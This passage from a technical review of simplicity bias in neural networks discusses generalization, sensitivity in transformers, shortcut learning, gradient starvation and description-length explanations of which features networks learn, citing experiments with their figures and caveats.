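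The agreement is less surprising than it might seem with 10^30 possible functions. Mingard and colleagues found that errors on different test images were nearly independent, so a function's probability is roughly the product of the probabilities of its outputs on each image. Two methods that tend to misclassify the same few images will therefore agree on the most probable functions. The experiment also can't measure P_SGD for functions with many errors, because training almost never finds them.

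Using a Gaussian process is a further limitation, because its features are fixed and it may differ from a random network of finite width. Models with similar accuracy can also have different distributions over functions. When Mingard and colleagues tested the infinite-width NTK model of gradient descent on the same MNIST task, its average error was similar, at 1.69 percent, but the functions it produced accounted for only 65.8 percent of the probability under SGD.

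### Simple targets and the strength of the bias

The number of functions with complexity K grows roughly as 2^K. If random weights produce each one with probability proportional to 2^(−K), the two factors cancel, and all levels of complexity are about equally likely. If the probability falls slightly more slowly, as 2^(−0.8K), the total grows as 2^(0.2K) and complex functions dominate, with those of complexity 100 together about 1,000 times as likely as those of complexity 50.

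In 2023, Mingard and colleagues showed this effect in tanh networks with 7 input bits. At σ = 1, random networks computed functions of all levels of complexity about equally often. At σ = 8, the simplest functions were still about 10^25 times as likely as the average function, but most random networks computed complex ones. They trained both kinds of network on 64 of the 128 inputs and tested them on the rest. Networks with σ = 8 did much worse than those with σ = 1 on simple targets and usually learned functions more complex than the target. Both did poorly on very complex targets.

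Changing σ also changes how training proceeds, so the optimizer could be responsible for the differences between the trained networks. To check this, Mingard and colleagues predicted the complexity of the learned functions without simulating training. A function that is wrong on a fraction ε of all inputs fits m random examples with probability about (1 − ε)^m. With ε = 0.1 and m = 64, that is about 0.1 percent. They multiplied (1 − ε)^m by the probability that random weights produce each level of complexity, and the result predicted the main differences.

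On MNIST and CIFAR-10, they similarly found that larger σ and more layers led to higher test error. When they randomized some of the MNIST labels, which makes the target more complex, the advantage of the more strongly biased networks shrank. But making the prediction without training is infeasible at this size, so these tests don't separate the effect of the parameter-function map from that of the optimizer. Chang and colleagues also cite Teney and colleagues, who varied the strength of simplicity bias in fully connected networks and found that a preference for simplicity improved performance on image tasks.

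The third premise has direct support only for the 7-bit tasks, where the experimenters chose the target and knew its complexity. For images, the main evidence that the true rule is simple is that networks with a simplicity bias learn it well. Inferring from this success that the rule is simple, and then explaining the success by that simplicity, would be circular.

### Architecture or optimizer

If the parameter-function map is the main reason neural networks generalize, methods that don't use gradients should generalize about as well as SGD. Chiang, Ni and colleagues (2023), in *Loss Landscapes Are All You Need*, tested this with "guess and check", which draws random weights until a setting fits every training example. They reported test accuracy comparable to SGD's and proposed the volume hypothesis, which is that among the weights that fit the training data, those that generalize well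 take up much more volume than those that don't.

Chiang and colleagues ran their guess-and-check experiments on LeNet, a small convolutional network, with 2 to 32 training images from two classes. They compared networks whose training loss was similar once the weights were normalized. In slides about the work, they acknowledge that SGD does much better without this matching, because guess and check mostly finds solutions with higher loss.

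Peleg and Hein's *Bias of Stochastic Gradient Descent or the Architecture* (2024) traced much of the apparent equality to SGD's starting weights. Chiang and colleagues had drawn each weight uniformly between −1 and 1. With weights this large, a network that classifies every training example correctly already has a very low loss, so its gradients are tiny and training nearly stops before the margin can grow.

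Peleg and Hein trained 2,000 networks with SGD and 2,000 with guess and check on 16 images of the digits 0 and 7. With the original starting weights, average test accuracy was 83.6 percent for SGD and 82.8 percent for guess and check. With a standard initialization, SGD reached 96.3 percent. The accuracy of guess and check didn't change, because rescaling the layers of this ReLU network doesn't affect its predictions.

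Peleg and Hein then varied the network's size. Greater width improved SGD but hardly affected guess and check, which suggests that the benefit came from the optimizer. Greater depth made both worse to a similar extent, which suggests that the architecture was responsible. These conclusions concern tiny training sets, and Peleg and Hein don't claim that depth is harmful in general.

Guess and check measures the typical fitting network directly, but the number of guesses needed grows very quickly with the number of examples. Coin flips would match 32 binary labels about once in 4 billion tries, and random guesses would match 600 labels from ten classes once in 10^600. *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (Pakman, Kreimer and Berchenko, 2026) reached 600 examples by using the Wang-Landau algorithm instead. The algorithm takes a random walk through weight settings and increasingly avoids combinations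 of training and test accuracy that it has visited often. The penalties needed to even out the visits give an estimate of how many weight settings have each combination.

They applied it to convolutional networks whose weights can only be +1 or −1. The table gives results for their smallest network, which has about 76,000 weights. "Random" is the most common test accuracy among weight settings that fit all the training images, and the last column is the random networks' test error divided by gradient descent's.

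| Dataset | Training images | Random | Gradient descent | Gap (points) | Error ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST | 30 | 28.5% | 58.7% | 30.2 | 1.7 |
| MNIST | 300 | 66.6% | 83.2% | 16.6 | 2.0 |
| MNIST | 600 | 75.0% | 88.5% | 13.5 | 2.2 |
| Fashion MNIST | 30 | 31.7% | 58.8% | 27.1 | 1.7 |
| Fashion MNIST | 300 | 62.1% | 76.5% | 14.4 | 1.6 |
| Fashion MNIST | 600 | 67.3% | 76.4% | 9.1 | 1.4 |

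Pakman and colleagues conclude that the optimizer matters most when data are scarce and that its advantage generally shrinks as data grow. This could reconcile Peleg and Hein's results with those of Yang and colleagues (2026), who studied larger datasets and often found that typical low-loss networks generalize as well as SGD-trained ones, or better. But the conclusion depends on how the advantage is measured. On MNIST, the gap in accuracy shrinks while the error ratio grows, so only the Fashion MNIST results clearly show the advantage shrinking. The method is also slow, with one run taking 645 hours, and networks with two-valued weights may behave differently from ordinary ones.

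Volume alone can't explain generalization, because whether a function generalizes depends on the true labels as well as on the network. Volume can even favor functions that fit the data poorly. *Renormalized Entropy from Symmetries* (2026) studies Langevin dynamics, which is gradient descent with added random noise. It predicts that as explicit regularization vanishes, the function that always outputs zero comes to dominate, even if other functions have much lower loss. In an experiment, an unregularized ReLU network drifted toward the zero function.

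### Measuring the complexity of a learned function

Testing any of these claims on a large network requires measuring the complexity of the function it has learned. The main candidate measures capture different properties.

| Measure | What it requires | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Compressed length of the outputs | outputs on every input, or on a sample | patterns the compressor doesn't recognize |
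| Number of linear regions | a count of the pieces of a piecewise-linear function | how much the slope changes between pieces |
| Local volume or learning coefficient | many loss evaluations near the trained weights | distant weights that compute the same function |
| Effective degree | outputs along lines between pairs of examples | behavior away from those lines |

Compressing the full list of a function's outputs comes closest to measuring its description length, but the list grows from 128 entries for 7 input bits to over a billion for 30. For images, Mingard and colleagues therefore used the critical sample ratio in their 2023 experiments, which is the fraction of inputs that have a differently classified point nearby. Compressing the network's weights gives only an upper limit on the function's complexity, because a different set of weights might produce the same function and compress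 better.

Linear regions exist only in networks with piecewise-linear units such as ReLUs. Zhang and colleagues note in their 2026 work on polynomial measures that these regions are difficult to count in large networks and that the counts depend on the architecture.

Local volume measures how much of weight space around a trained network has nearly the same loss. The volume with loss within ε of the minimum shrinks roughly in proportion to ε^λ, where λ is the learning coefficient. For a single weight θ with loss θ², λ is ½ and the interval with loss below 10^(−8) has length 0.0002. With loss θ⁴, λ is ¼ and the interval has length 0.02. Reducing ε by a factor of 16 requires two more bits of precision in θ for the first loss but only one more for the second, so a smaller λ means a shorter description of the weights.

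Curvature ranks solutions differently than λ does. In the earlier model u·v, the solutions (4, ¼) and (1, 1) differ in sharpness, but both have λ = ½. *Neural networks generalize because of this one weird trick*, a post on the forum LessWrong, similarly argues that generalization depends on more than broad basins in the loss.

The local volume around one solution can also differ greatly from P(f), which sums over every region of weight space that computes f. *Sharp Minima Can Generalize* (2025) points out that the volume hypothesis could hold even if each good solution occupies a small region, as long as there are many such regions.

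Zhang and colleagues use a polynomial score called effective degree. They fit a sum of Chebyshev polynomials, a standard family with one polynomial of each degree k, to the network's output along each line between two examples. If c_k is the coefficient of the polynomial of degree k, the score is the sum of k·|c_k|, averaged over many lines. Each line requires extra network evaluations and a small linear fit.

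Effective degree and the number of linear regions can rank functions in opposite orders. For z running from −1 to 1 along a line, |z| has two linear pieces, while a close piecewise-linear approximation to z² might have 100. But the effective degree of z² is 1, and that of |z| is about 1.7 if the fit includes degrees up to 10, because many polynomials are needed to reproduce its kink.

In tests by Zhang and colleagues, effective degree tracked the gap between training and test accuracy better than sharpness did. They also followed a network learning division modulo 97, a task on which networks can memorize the training data long before they generalize. Effective degree rose during memorization, peaked around when validation loss dropped, and then fell, while the weight norm kept rising.

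Adding effective degree to the training loss as a penalty raised a small vision transformer's accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 87.8 to 90.0 percent. Replacing the outputs at the ends of each line with the true labels raised it further, to 90.8 percent. The penalty can hurt performance when a simple feature is easy to use but unreliable on new data.

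## Sensitivity in transformers and language models

Sensitivity measures how often a small change to an input changes a function's output. It is much easier to estimate than description length, because a random sample of inputs is enough. Most research on it concerns transformers, the architecture behind large language models.

### Sensitivity and degree

For a function that maps n bits to +1 or −1, the sensitivity at an input is the number of bits that would change the output if flipped alone. The average sensitivity is the mean of this number over all 2^n inputs. Dividing the average by n gives the probability that flipping a random bit of a random input changes the output. This probability is about ½ for a typical random function.

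| Function | Sensitivity at an input | Average sensitivity | Average for n = 101 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First bit | always 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Majority | about n/2 near a tie, otherwise 0 | about 0.8·√n | 8.0 |
| Parity of all bits | always n | n | 101 |

With 101 bits, 16 percent of inputs split 51 to 50. Majority has sensitivity 51 at those inputs and 0 at all others.

When the function is written as a weighted sum of products of bits, its average sensitivity also equals the sum, over all products, of the squared weight times the number of bits in the product. The squared weights sum to 1, so average sensitivity is a weighted average of product lengths and can't exceed the degree. For the majority of three bits, each of the four squared weights is ¼, so the average sensitivity is (1 + 1 + 1 + 3)/4 = 1.5.

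A function's degree can be far larger than its average sensitivity. For example, a function that outputs +1 only when all 20 of its bits are +1 has degree 20 but an average sensitivity of about 0.00004. A bias toward low sensitivity therefore allows products of many bits if their weights are small.

### Transformers and LSTMs on functions of bits

A transformer keeps a vector for every position in its input. Its attention heads take weighted averages of these vectors, with weights that depend on the vectors themselves. An LSTM instead processes one symbol at a time and updates a fixed-size internal state.

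Bhattamishra, Patel and colleagues (2022) compared transformers with LSTMs in *Simplicity Bias in Transformers and their Ability to Learn Sparse Boolean Functions*. When they drew the weights of untrained models uniformly between −10 and 10, transformers were much more likely than LSTMs to compute functions of very low sensitivity. With standard initialization, both had low sensitivity, and the transformers' was somewhat lower. They then trained both on 1,000 random 40-bit strings with random labels. Sensitivity rose during training in both, but among models that fitted every label, the transformers had lower sensitivity.

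The next experiments used functions that depend on only a few bits, with full parity for contrast.

| Target | Transformers on new data | LSTMs on new data |
|---|---|---|
| Parity of 4 out of 40 bits | generalize well | near chance, despite fitting the training data |
| Parity of all 40 bits | struggle even to fit the training data | generalize well |
| Random function of 5 out of 50 bits, with 10% of training labels wrong | perfect on all ten datasets | struggle to exceed 75% |

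Full parity suits an LSTM because the network can compute it by remembering one bit, the parity so far. On sparse parity, transformers reached perfect test accuracy even when 5 to 20 percent of the training labels were wrong, although some began to fit the wrong labels after much longer training.

These differences depend on the size of the problem. With 20 bits, both architectures learned both kinds of parity. Transformers overfitted the parity of 4 out of 40 bits when trained on only 1,000 examples, and they generalized poorly on functions of 5 out of 100 bits.

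Bhattamishra and colleagues caution that low-sensitivity bias doesn't directly explain the success on sparse parity. The bias could favour the true function over one that memorizes the data, but it can't guide training to the right four bits, because all 91,390 four-bit parities have the same average sensitivity. Two of their results also don't fit their hypothesis. The architectures performed similarly on variable-length versions of the sparse tasks, and transformers didn't consistently reach lower sensitivity on two sets of film reviews.

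### Images and text

In *Transformers Learn Low Sensitivity Functions*, Vasudeva, Fu and colleagues (2025) extended the measure to images and text. They added random noise to one patch of an image, or to the vector that represents one token, and checked whether the predicted class changed, repeating this for every patch or token to calculate the sensitivity. Transformers were less sensitive than convolutional networks and two other architectures on images, and less sensitive than LSTMs on text. The text result differs from the one on film reviews, possibly because the two groups measured sensitivity differently.

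Low sensitivity guarantees that a function of bits is somewhat robust to noise. If each bit flips independently with probability p, the output changes with probability at most p times the average sensitivity. With p = 0.01 and 101 bits, this upper bound is 1 percent for the function that returns the first bit and 8 percent for majority. The parity of all 101 bits changes 43.5 percent of the time.

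Vasudeva and colleagues found a similar link on CIFAR-10-C, a version of CIFAR-10 with corrupted test images. Transformers were more robust than convolutional networks, and penalizing sensitivity during training made them even more robust. The effect of the penalty is better evidence than the comparison between architectures, which differ in many ways. But they applied the penalty through data augmentation, and training on perturbed images may directly improve robustness to similar corruptions.

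They also tested whether transformers are biased toward low sensitivity or only toward using few distinct tokens. In their artificial sequences, two rules predict the label. One depends on the presence of a marker token specific to the label, and the other depends on which of two larger groups of tokens is more common.

| Dataset | Copies of the marker | Split between the groups | Less sensitive rule | Rule the model used |
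|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 3 to 2 | marker | marker |
| Second | 1 | 12 to 5 | group count | group count |

Replacing one token can reverse a 3-to-2 split but not a 12-to-5 split. The model, a single attention layer, used the less sensitive rule both times, even when that rule depended on many different tokens. However, the less sensitive rule also had the stronger signal in each dataset, which could explain the result without a bias toward low sensitivity.

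In the lazy regime, Vasudeva and colleagues prove that transformers with linear attention have a weak bias toward shorter products. Among products of even length, and separately among those of odd length, the NTK's eigenvalues never increase with length. Within each group, a longer product therefore can't be learned faster than a shorter one, but the two could be learned equally fast.

### Why full parity is hard

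Transformers can represent full parity, but training rarely finds the weights that do so on long inputs. Hahn and Rofin (2024), in *Why are Sensitive Functions Hard for Transformers?*, trace this to how attention combines positions:

1. If a head spreads its weight evenly over n positions, flipping one bit changes the average by only 2/n, or 0.02 for n = 100.
2. Parity requires each of these small changes to reverse the output. The transformer therefore needs large weights or strong amplification by layer normalization, which makes small differences large when the standard deviation it divides by is tiny.
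3. The amplification must grow with input length. If the weights stay bounded, its average square must grow at least about as fast as the average sensitivity divided by √n, ignoring logarithms. For parity this is √n, while for majority and the first bit no growth is necessary.
4. A small random change to the weights usually makes the tiny standard deviation larger, which removes the amplification.

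A simpler formula shows the same fragility. If m is the fraction of the n bits that equal −1, then the parity is cos(πn·m). For n = 100 and m = ½, a 1 percent error in the factor πn changes the output from 1 to 0. For n = 10 and m = 0.4, the same error changes it only from 1 to 0.99.

Hahn and Rofin prove a lower bound on how much even a tiny random change to a transformer's weights changes its output on very long inputs. The mean squared change is at least the function's average sensitivity divided by the input length, minus a term that is negligible in wide networks. For parity, this bound is close to 1, which is the squared error of a model that always outputs 0. For majority and the first bit, it shrinks to zero as inputs get longer.

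In their experiments on inputs of 4 to 30 bits, solutions for parity became sharper as inputs got longer. Solutions for majority and the first bit were orders of magnitude flatter and changed little with length. During training on 25-bit parity, sharpness jumped just as the loss dropped to zero.

They also trained transformers on part of the input-output table of random 10-bit functions. The learned functions had lower average sensitivity than the random ones. They then trained new transformers on the full tables of both the random and the learned functions. These transformers found flatter solutions for the learned functions, as the theory predicts.

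Writing out intermediate steps removes the difficulty. If a transformer outputs the parity of the first bit, then of the first two bits, and so on, each step depends only on the previous answer and one new bit. Sharpness stayed low in this setup even for inputs of about 300 bits.

The theorem describes solutions, not how training reaches them, so explaining what transformers learn also requires evidence that training favours flat solutions. The theorem covers transformers in which every position can attend to every other. Most language models use causal attention, where each position attends only to itself and earlier positions, and Hahn and Rofin leave that case open.

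### Random transformers and very long inputs

Training usually starts with attention spread almost evenly. *Lost in the Middle at Birth* (2026) calculates that in a wide causal transformer with standard random weights, position i initially gives an attention weight of about 1/i to itself and to each earlier position. *Conditioned Initialization for Attention* argues that the choice of starting weights biases the rest of training. It proposes an initialization meant to make optimization easier, not to produce a particular simplicity bias.

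Kövér, Butoi and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding the Parameter Space Geometry of Transformers Encoding Boolean Functions*, study inputs with zero sensitivity, where flipping any single bit leaves the output unchanged. They prove that a transformer with width D, L layers and random weights has, with probability 1, at least N^((D−1)/(2L) − 5) such inputs at every sufficiently large input length N. By comparison, a function chosen uniformly from all functions of N bits has only about a 63 percent chance of having any. The proof assumes that the output must clear a fixed threshold to count as an answer, and that layer normalization has no stability constant in its denominator.

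Every input to full parity has nonzero sensitivity, so almost every choice of weights fails to compute it on long enough inputs. The same is true of the first-bit function, which has sensitivity 1 everywhere. Yet in experiments with 100-bit inputs, every transformer trained on the first-bit function or majority learned it perfectly, while those trained on parity failed.

If an attention head's scores stay fixed, it gives the first bit less weight as the input gets longer. Suppose it scores the first position 10 and all others 0. For an input of length n, the first position then receives a weight of e^10/(e^10 + n − 1), which is 99.6 percent for n = 100 but 2 percent for n = 1,000,000.

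The theorem's formula implies a minimum input length, though the theorem doesn't state one. For width 512 and six layers, it guarantees that about N^37.6 inputs of length N have zero sensitivity. At N = 100 that would be about 10^75 inputs, but only about 10^30 exist. The guarantee therefore can't hold below N = 312, and the true threshold may be much higher.

Training can also find solutions that have zero probability under random weights. In the two-weight example at the start, gradient descent converges to the line of solutions, even though random weights have zero probability of landing exactly on it. Kövér and colleagues argue that sampling random weights that fit the data would inherit the bias, but acknowledge that training isn't exactly this kind of sampling.

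Real implementations do include a small stability constant. Kövér and colleagues prove that, with this constant, any fixed transformer fails on every non-constant function, including majority, once inputs are long enough. Results at infinite length therefore don't separate the functions that transformers learn easily from those they don't. For models of practical size, the experiments at specific lengths are more informative.

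### Learning from noisy inputs

A preference for low sensitivity can help when labels are wrong but hurt when inputs are corrupted. In *Trapped by Simplicity*, Peters, Deng and colleagues (2026) compute each label from a clean bit string, then flip each bit with probability p before training. They test the trained model on clean strings.

On majorities of 3 or 5 bits, the median transformer did better than the best of 300 LSTMs at modest noise levels. Transformers also learned the parity of 4 out of 20 bits from noisy inputs more often than LSTMs did. But on random functions of a few bits, transformers typically failed on clean strings, even when their accuracy on noisy strings was close to the best possible.

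The difference arises because noise can change which function predicts best. Parity remains the best predictor of its own labels under noise, as does the majority of an odd number of bits. But a function that outputs +1 only when three particular bits are all +1 does not when p is 0.25. If the noisy bits are all +1, the clean ones were all +1 with a probability of only 0.75³, or 42 percent, so the best rule for noisy inputs is to always answer −1. This rule has zero sensitivity and is 87.5 percent accurate, compared with 85.5 percent for the true function.

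Peters and colleagues found that the best rule for noisy inputs is rarely more sensitive than the true function. They attribute the failures to this combined with simplicity bias. In the three-bit example, however, any learner that minimizes error on noisy data will choose the wrong function, whatever its bias. Simplicity bias matters more when a wrong function and the true one predict noisy data about equally well. They constructed such a case and found that transformers could get stuck on the wrong function.

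### Noise stability and large language models

*Noise Stability of Transformer Models* (Haris, Zhang and Yoshida, 2026) proposes replacing average sensitivity with noise stability, which perturbs all inputs at once. For a function of bits, each bit is kept with probability ρ and otherwise redrawn at random, and noise stability is the average product of the outputs before and after. If the function is written as a weighted sum of products of bits, its noise stability is the sum of each product's squared weight times ρ^k, where k is the number of bits in the product.

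| Function of 101 bits | Average sensitivity | Noise stability at ρ = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|
| First bit | 1 | 0.90 |
| Majority | 8.0 | 0.71 |
| Parity of all bits | 101 | 0.00002 |

As inputs get longer, the majority function's average sensitivity grows without limit, but its noise stability stays near 0.71. Noise stability also extends to real-valued inputs by replacing each input x with ρx + √(1 − ρ²)·z, where x and z are independent Gaussians with variance 1.

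Haris and colleagues report that rewarding noise stability during training cut the time needed to generalize by about 35 percent on synthetic tasks, such as modular addition and sparse parity, and by 75 percent on next-token prediction. This shows that noise stability is useful for training, but not that ordinary training favours stable functions.

The experiments on bits used small models trained for one task. Haris and colleagues studied pretrained language models, measuring how strongly the output depends on each token in sequences of 256 tokens. In GPT-2, RoBERTa and Gemma-2B, 5 to 10 tokens each accounted for at least a tenth of the total influence, with the first and last tokens usually the most influential. This concentration is substantial, since even five such tokens carry at least half of the influence. Haris and colleagues contrast the count with an upper bound of 1,024 from a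 theorem based on average sensitivity, but the contrast is weaker than it looks because no more than ten tokens can each account for a tenth of the total.

In contrast, Vasudeva and colleagues found that transformers tended to be equally sensitive to all tokens, while LSTMs were more sensitive to recent ones. The two studies used different measures and models. The measurements on pretrained models don't include another architecture trained on the same text, so they can't show whether the concentration comes from the transformer, its training or the language itself.

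## Spurious features and extrapolation

A simplicity bias helps when the simplest rule that fits the training data is the intended one. Otherwise it leads to a rule that works only on data like the training set. For example, if most water birds in a set of photographs appear in front of water, a network can label most of them from the background. The background is then a spurious feature, or shortcut, which is a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not where people will use the model. Researchers have no agreed formal definition, as *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective* (2026) points out. Some require the feature's link to the label to be non-causal, while others require only that the link fail when the data change.

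### Relying on the simplest feature

In *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*, Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) built datasets in which several features each predict the label perfectly. They call a feature simpler if a decision boundary needs fewer straight pieces to reach the best accuracy the feature allows. In one dataset with 50 inputs, a single threshold on the first input separates the classes, because one class lies between −1 and −0.1 and the other between 0.1 and 1. In each of the other 49 inputs, the classes alternate across five intervals. For an image version, they joined MNIST digits to CIFAR-10 photographs, pairing zeros with cars and ones with trucks.

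Shah and colleagues tested which features a trained network uses by shuffling a feature's values among the test examples, which breaks its link to the label. Shuffling the simple input reduced accuracy to chance. Shuffling all the complex inputs together changed neither the predictions nor their confidence. The result was the same with 249 complex inputs and one simple one. On the joined images, four convolutional networks did not use the photographs, although one of them, GoogLeNet, reached 95.4 percent accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

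A version with three intervals shows why. The simple input x1 equals the label y, while x2 is 0 for one class and −1 or +1, equally often, for the other. Early in training, the gradient for a hidden unit's weight on input i is roughly the average of y·x_i. This average is 1 for x1 and close to zero for x2, because the positive and negative values cancel. The weight on x1 therefore grows first, as in a staircase function. But x1 explains the whole label here, unlike in a staircase function, so the weight on x2 never gets a signal to grow. Shah and colleagues prove that in a network with one hidden layer and d inputs, the weights on x1 end up about √d times as large as those on x2, ignoring logarithmic factors.

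The preference for simple inputs can also lower accuracy on data from the training distribution. In another dataset, the simple input allows at most 95 percent accuracy, while each complex input allows 100 percent. Networks reached 100 percent when trained on the complex inputs alone, but when the simple input was included, they ignored the complex ones and reached 94 to 95 percent. Neither averaging several networks nor training on adversarially perturbed examples made them use the complex inputs.

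These datasets separate simple from complex features much more sharply than natural data do. *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks* notes that earlier demonstrations relied on partly artificial images because "feature" had no general definition.

### Gradient starvation

*Gradient Starvation* (Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues, 2020) studies how learning one feature can make it harder to learn another. Under the logistic loss, an example's contribution to the gradient is proportional to 1/(1 + e^q), where q is the model's confidence in the correct class. This factor is 0.5 at q = 0 but only 0.007 at q = 5. Once one feature makes q large, little gradient remains for learning the others.

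A linear model trained on a single example illustrates the effect. Let (s1, s2) be the example's two features multiplied by its label, which is ±1. With a weight-decay penalty of ½λ‖w‖², the loss is lowest when each weight w_i equals s_i/(λ(1 + e^q)), where q is the sum of the two features' contributions, s_i·w_i. The table uses λ = 0.01 and keeps s2 at 1.

| Strength s1 | Contribution of feature 1 | Contribution of feature 2 |
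|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3.36 |
| 1 | 1.96 | 1.96 |
| 4 | 5.36 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 7.17 | 0.07 |

The second feature is equally informative in every row, but the model uses it less as the first gets stronger. Pezeshki and colleagues define gradient starvation as this effect, a fall in the response to one feature when another gets stronger. They prove that it occurs in lazy networks with weight decay when two features of unequal strength overlap slightly across the examples. Their "features" are singular directions of the network's gradient features, which need not match visible properties such as colour or shape.

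Spectral decoupling penalizes the network's outputs instead of its weights, adding ½λq² to the loss for each example with output q. If a network in the lazy regime can set every training output independently, all examples end at the same confidence, which is 3.36 for λ = 0.01. A strong feature can then no longer push some examples to very high confidence while training largely neglects others.

The experiments used Colored MNIST, where colour agrees with the label in 80 to 90 percent of training images but 10 percent of test images. A classifier that uses only the digit's shape can reach at most 75 percent accuracy because of random label errors. The experiments also used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity faces, where the task was to tell blond from dark hair and blond men made up 0.85 percent of the training images.

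| Test | Ordinary training | Spectral decoupling |
|---|---|---|
| Colored MNIST | 23.7% | 68.4% |
| CelebA, average | 94.6% | 91.6% |
| CelebA, worst group | 40.4% | 83.2% |

The method doesn't remove the shortcut. On images that contained only colour, both Colored MNIST networks followed the colour and scored 9.4 percent. The decoupled network was less confident, so the digit's shape could outweigh the colour when both were present. Every method in the comparison was also tuned on the Colored MNIST test data, and the CelebA version has four settings to tune. Someone who doesn't know which shortcut to expect may not get such large gains.

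### Availability and predictive power

In *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023) distinguish a feature's predictivity from its availability. Predictivity is the fraction of examples in which the feature's sign matches the label. Availability is how easily a model can extract the feature. They vary availability by scaling the feature up or passing it through random nonlinear layers.

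They generated data from a core feature with a predictivity of 90 percent and a less predictive shortcut, then measured how much more a network relied on the shortcut than the best possible classifier would. When the shortcut was 64 times as large as the core feature, networks relied on it too much even if its predictivity was 85 percent. The bias grew with depth and was stronger with ReLU or tanh units than with linear ones. Changing a feature's scale did affect the linear model in the earlier example with centimetres and millimetres, but that model had only one training example, which left its weights undetermined. Here 3,200 overlapping examples were enough to determine a linear classifier with 100 inputs.

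Hermann and colleagues also find that a two-layer ReLU network in the lazy regime favours the feature with the larger product a·μ, where a is the feature's scale and μ is the distance of each class mean from zero, in standard deviations. A shortcut with 85 percent predictivity (μ = 1.04) therefore needs a scale only about 1.24 times that of a feature with 90 percent predictivity (μ = 1.28) to be favoured. The analysis predicts the direction of this bias better than its size, because it approximates the kernel by a quadratic and the two features' effects first differ in a ninth derivative.

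In photographs, a feature's area affects its availability. Networks trained on bird photographs relied on the background more than its predictivity justified, and removing the background's colour or patches of the background improved their accuracy on birds in unusual places. Availability and predictivity are harder to separate outside such controlled tests. *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK* (2026) found that a feature's measured availability rises with its correlation with the label, and that the measure can miss a shortcut the network learns after another one.

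Availability may also explain a shortcut in images of textures. In *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning*, Şirin, Hou and colleagues (2026) trained networks on tissue samples, fabrics, terrain and other images in which fine patterns identify the class. The networks relied mainly on a few of the lowest image frequencies, which carry shading and other background effects. Removing these frequencies from both training and test images raised accuracy by up to 10 percent on ordinary test images and by up to 40 percent on those with artificial fog. On CIFAR-10, where shapes matter more, accuracy on ordinary images rose by only 0.6 percent.

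These results concern frequency within the image, not how quickly the classifier's output changes. After removing the low frequencies, Şirin and colleagues also rescaled the images to a standard spread, which amplifies the remaining detail. Part of the gain may therefore come from making fine patterns more available. The effect of removal varied among large pretrained models. On the terrain images, removing the low frequencies helped DINOv2 slightly but sharply reduced the accuracy of CLIP, which depended heavily on them.

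A simplicity bias can also produce unequal results without any shortcut. *Simplicity Bias Leads to Amplified Performance Disparities* (2022) reports that a network can do worse on one group than another, even with balanced data, because that group's examples are more complex for that network.

### Wide margins that small changes can cross

Gradient descent favours large margins, but this does not guarantee that a network will resist small changes to the input, because the theorems for networks measure the margin relative to the size of the weights, not as a distance in input space. *The Double-Edged Sword of Implicit Bias* (Frei, Vardi and colleagues, 2023) shows that these two measures can differ greatly.

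Their data form k clusters in d dimensions. Every cluster centre has length √d, the centres are nearly at right angles to one another, and each cluster belongs to one of two classes. They compare two ways to classify such data:

- A linear classifier adds up all the centres, each multiplied by its label and divided by d. Its output at every centre is the correct label, +1 or −1, but its gradient has length √(k/d). A change of length √(d/k) is therefore enough to bring the output to zero.
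- A ReLU network can instead use one hidden unit per cluster, which switches on only near that cluster's centre. To change the predicted class, one has to switch on a unit of the opposite class, which takes a change of about 0.7·√d.

For d = 10,000 and k = 100, the required changes are 10 and 71, while the centres are 141 apart. Frei and colleagues prove that, given enough examples from each cluster, a two-layer ReLU network at any KKT point of the margin problem classifies new examples well. But if both classes contain a fixed share of the clusters, a change of order √(d/k) flips almost every prediction. The same change, up to sign, works for nearly all examples and all such networks. This matches the observation that one perturbation can fool a real network on many images and often fools other networks too.

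In *Feature Averaging*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) show how gradient descent reaches this solution on similar data. Starting from small weights, each hidden unit learns an average of cluster centres instead of specializing in one. Two-class labels allow this because they don't require the network to tell apart clusters of the same class. When Li and colleagues trained on cluster labels and then combined the outputs into two classes, the network provably reached the best possible order of robustness, √d. Cluster labels require knowing the clusters in advance, and the proof covers networks in which only the first layer is trained.

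### Data size and the choice of feature

More data can move a network from a shortcut to a more complex feature. Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, explain this using description length. To transmit the labels of N examples to someone who already has the inputs, one can send a predictive rule and then the information needed to correct its predictions. The total cost is

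(bits to describe the rule) + N × (average bits per label, given the rule).

If a network learns the rule with the lowest total, which rule it learns depends on N. The table compares three hypothetical rules for the bird photographs. The last rule recognizes individual locations and uses the mix of birds found at each.

| Rule | Bits for the rule | Bits per label | Total, N = 1,000 | Total, N = 10,000 | Total, N = 100,000 |
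|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Background | 100 | 0.5 | 600 | 5,100 | 50,100 |
| Bird's shape | 1,000 | 0.1 | 1,100 | 2,000 | 11,000 |
| Shape and location | 5,000 | 0.02 | 5,020 | 5,200 | 7,000 |

The network favors a rule based on the bird's shape when it has between 2,250 and 50,000 examples. More data helps it stop relying on the background if it has fewer than 2,250, but beyond 50,000 more data leads it to a rule that may fail at new locations.

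Marty and colleagues tested this account by training small fully connected networks to tell images of the digits 0–4 from images of 5–9. In one test, colour predicted the label 75 percent of the time and the digit predicted it every time. In the other, the digit predicted the label 85 percent of the time. Combining colour with a pattern at the edge of the image was more accurate but required memorizing 100 patterns. The networks switched from colour to digit in the first test and from digit to pattern in the second. Across many variations, the predicted and observed switching points correlated at 0.976. However, the networks switched gradually, whereas the theory predicts a sudden change.

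The agreement is partly built into the way a rule's description length is measured. The length is the sum of the extra prediction errors a network makes before it learns a feature, when trained on growing datasets where only that feature is informative. A "short" rule is therefore one that this kind of network learns from few examples. The experiment shows that learning curves for separate features predict which one a network will use when several are present, but not that networks minimize description length in any language independent of the network.

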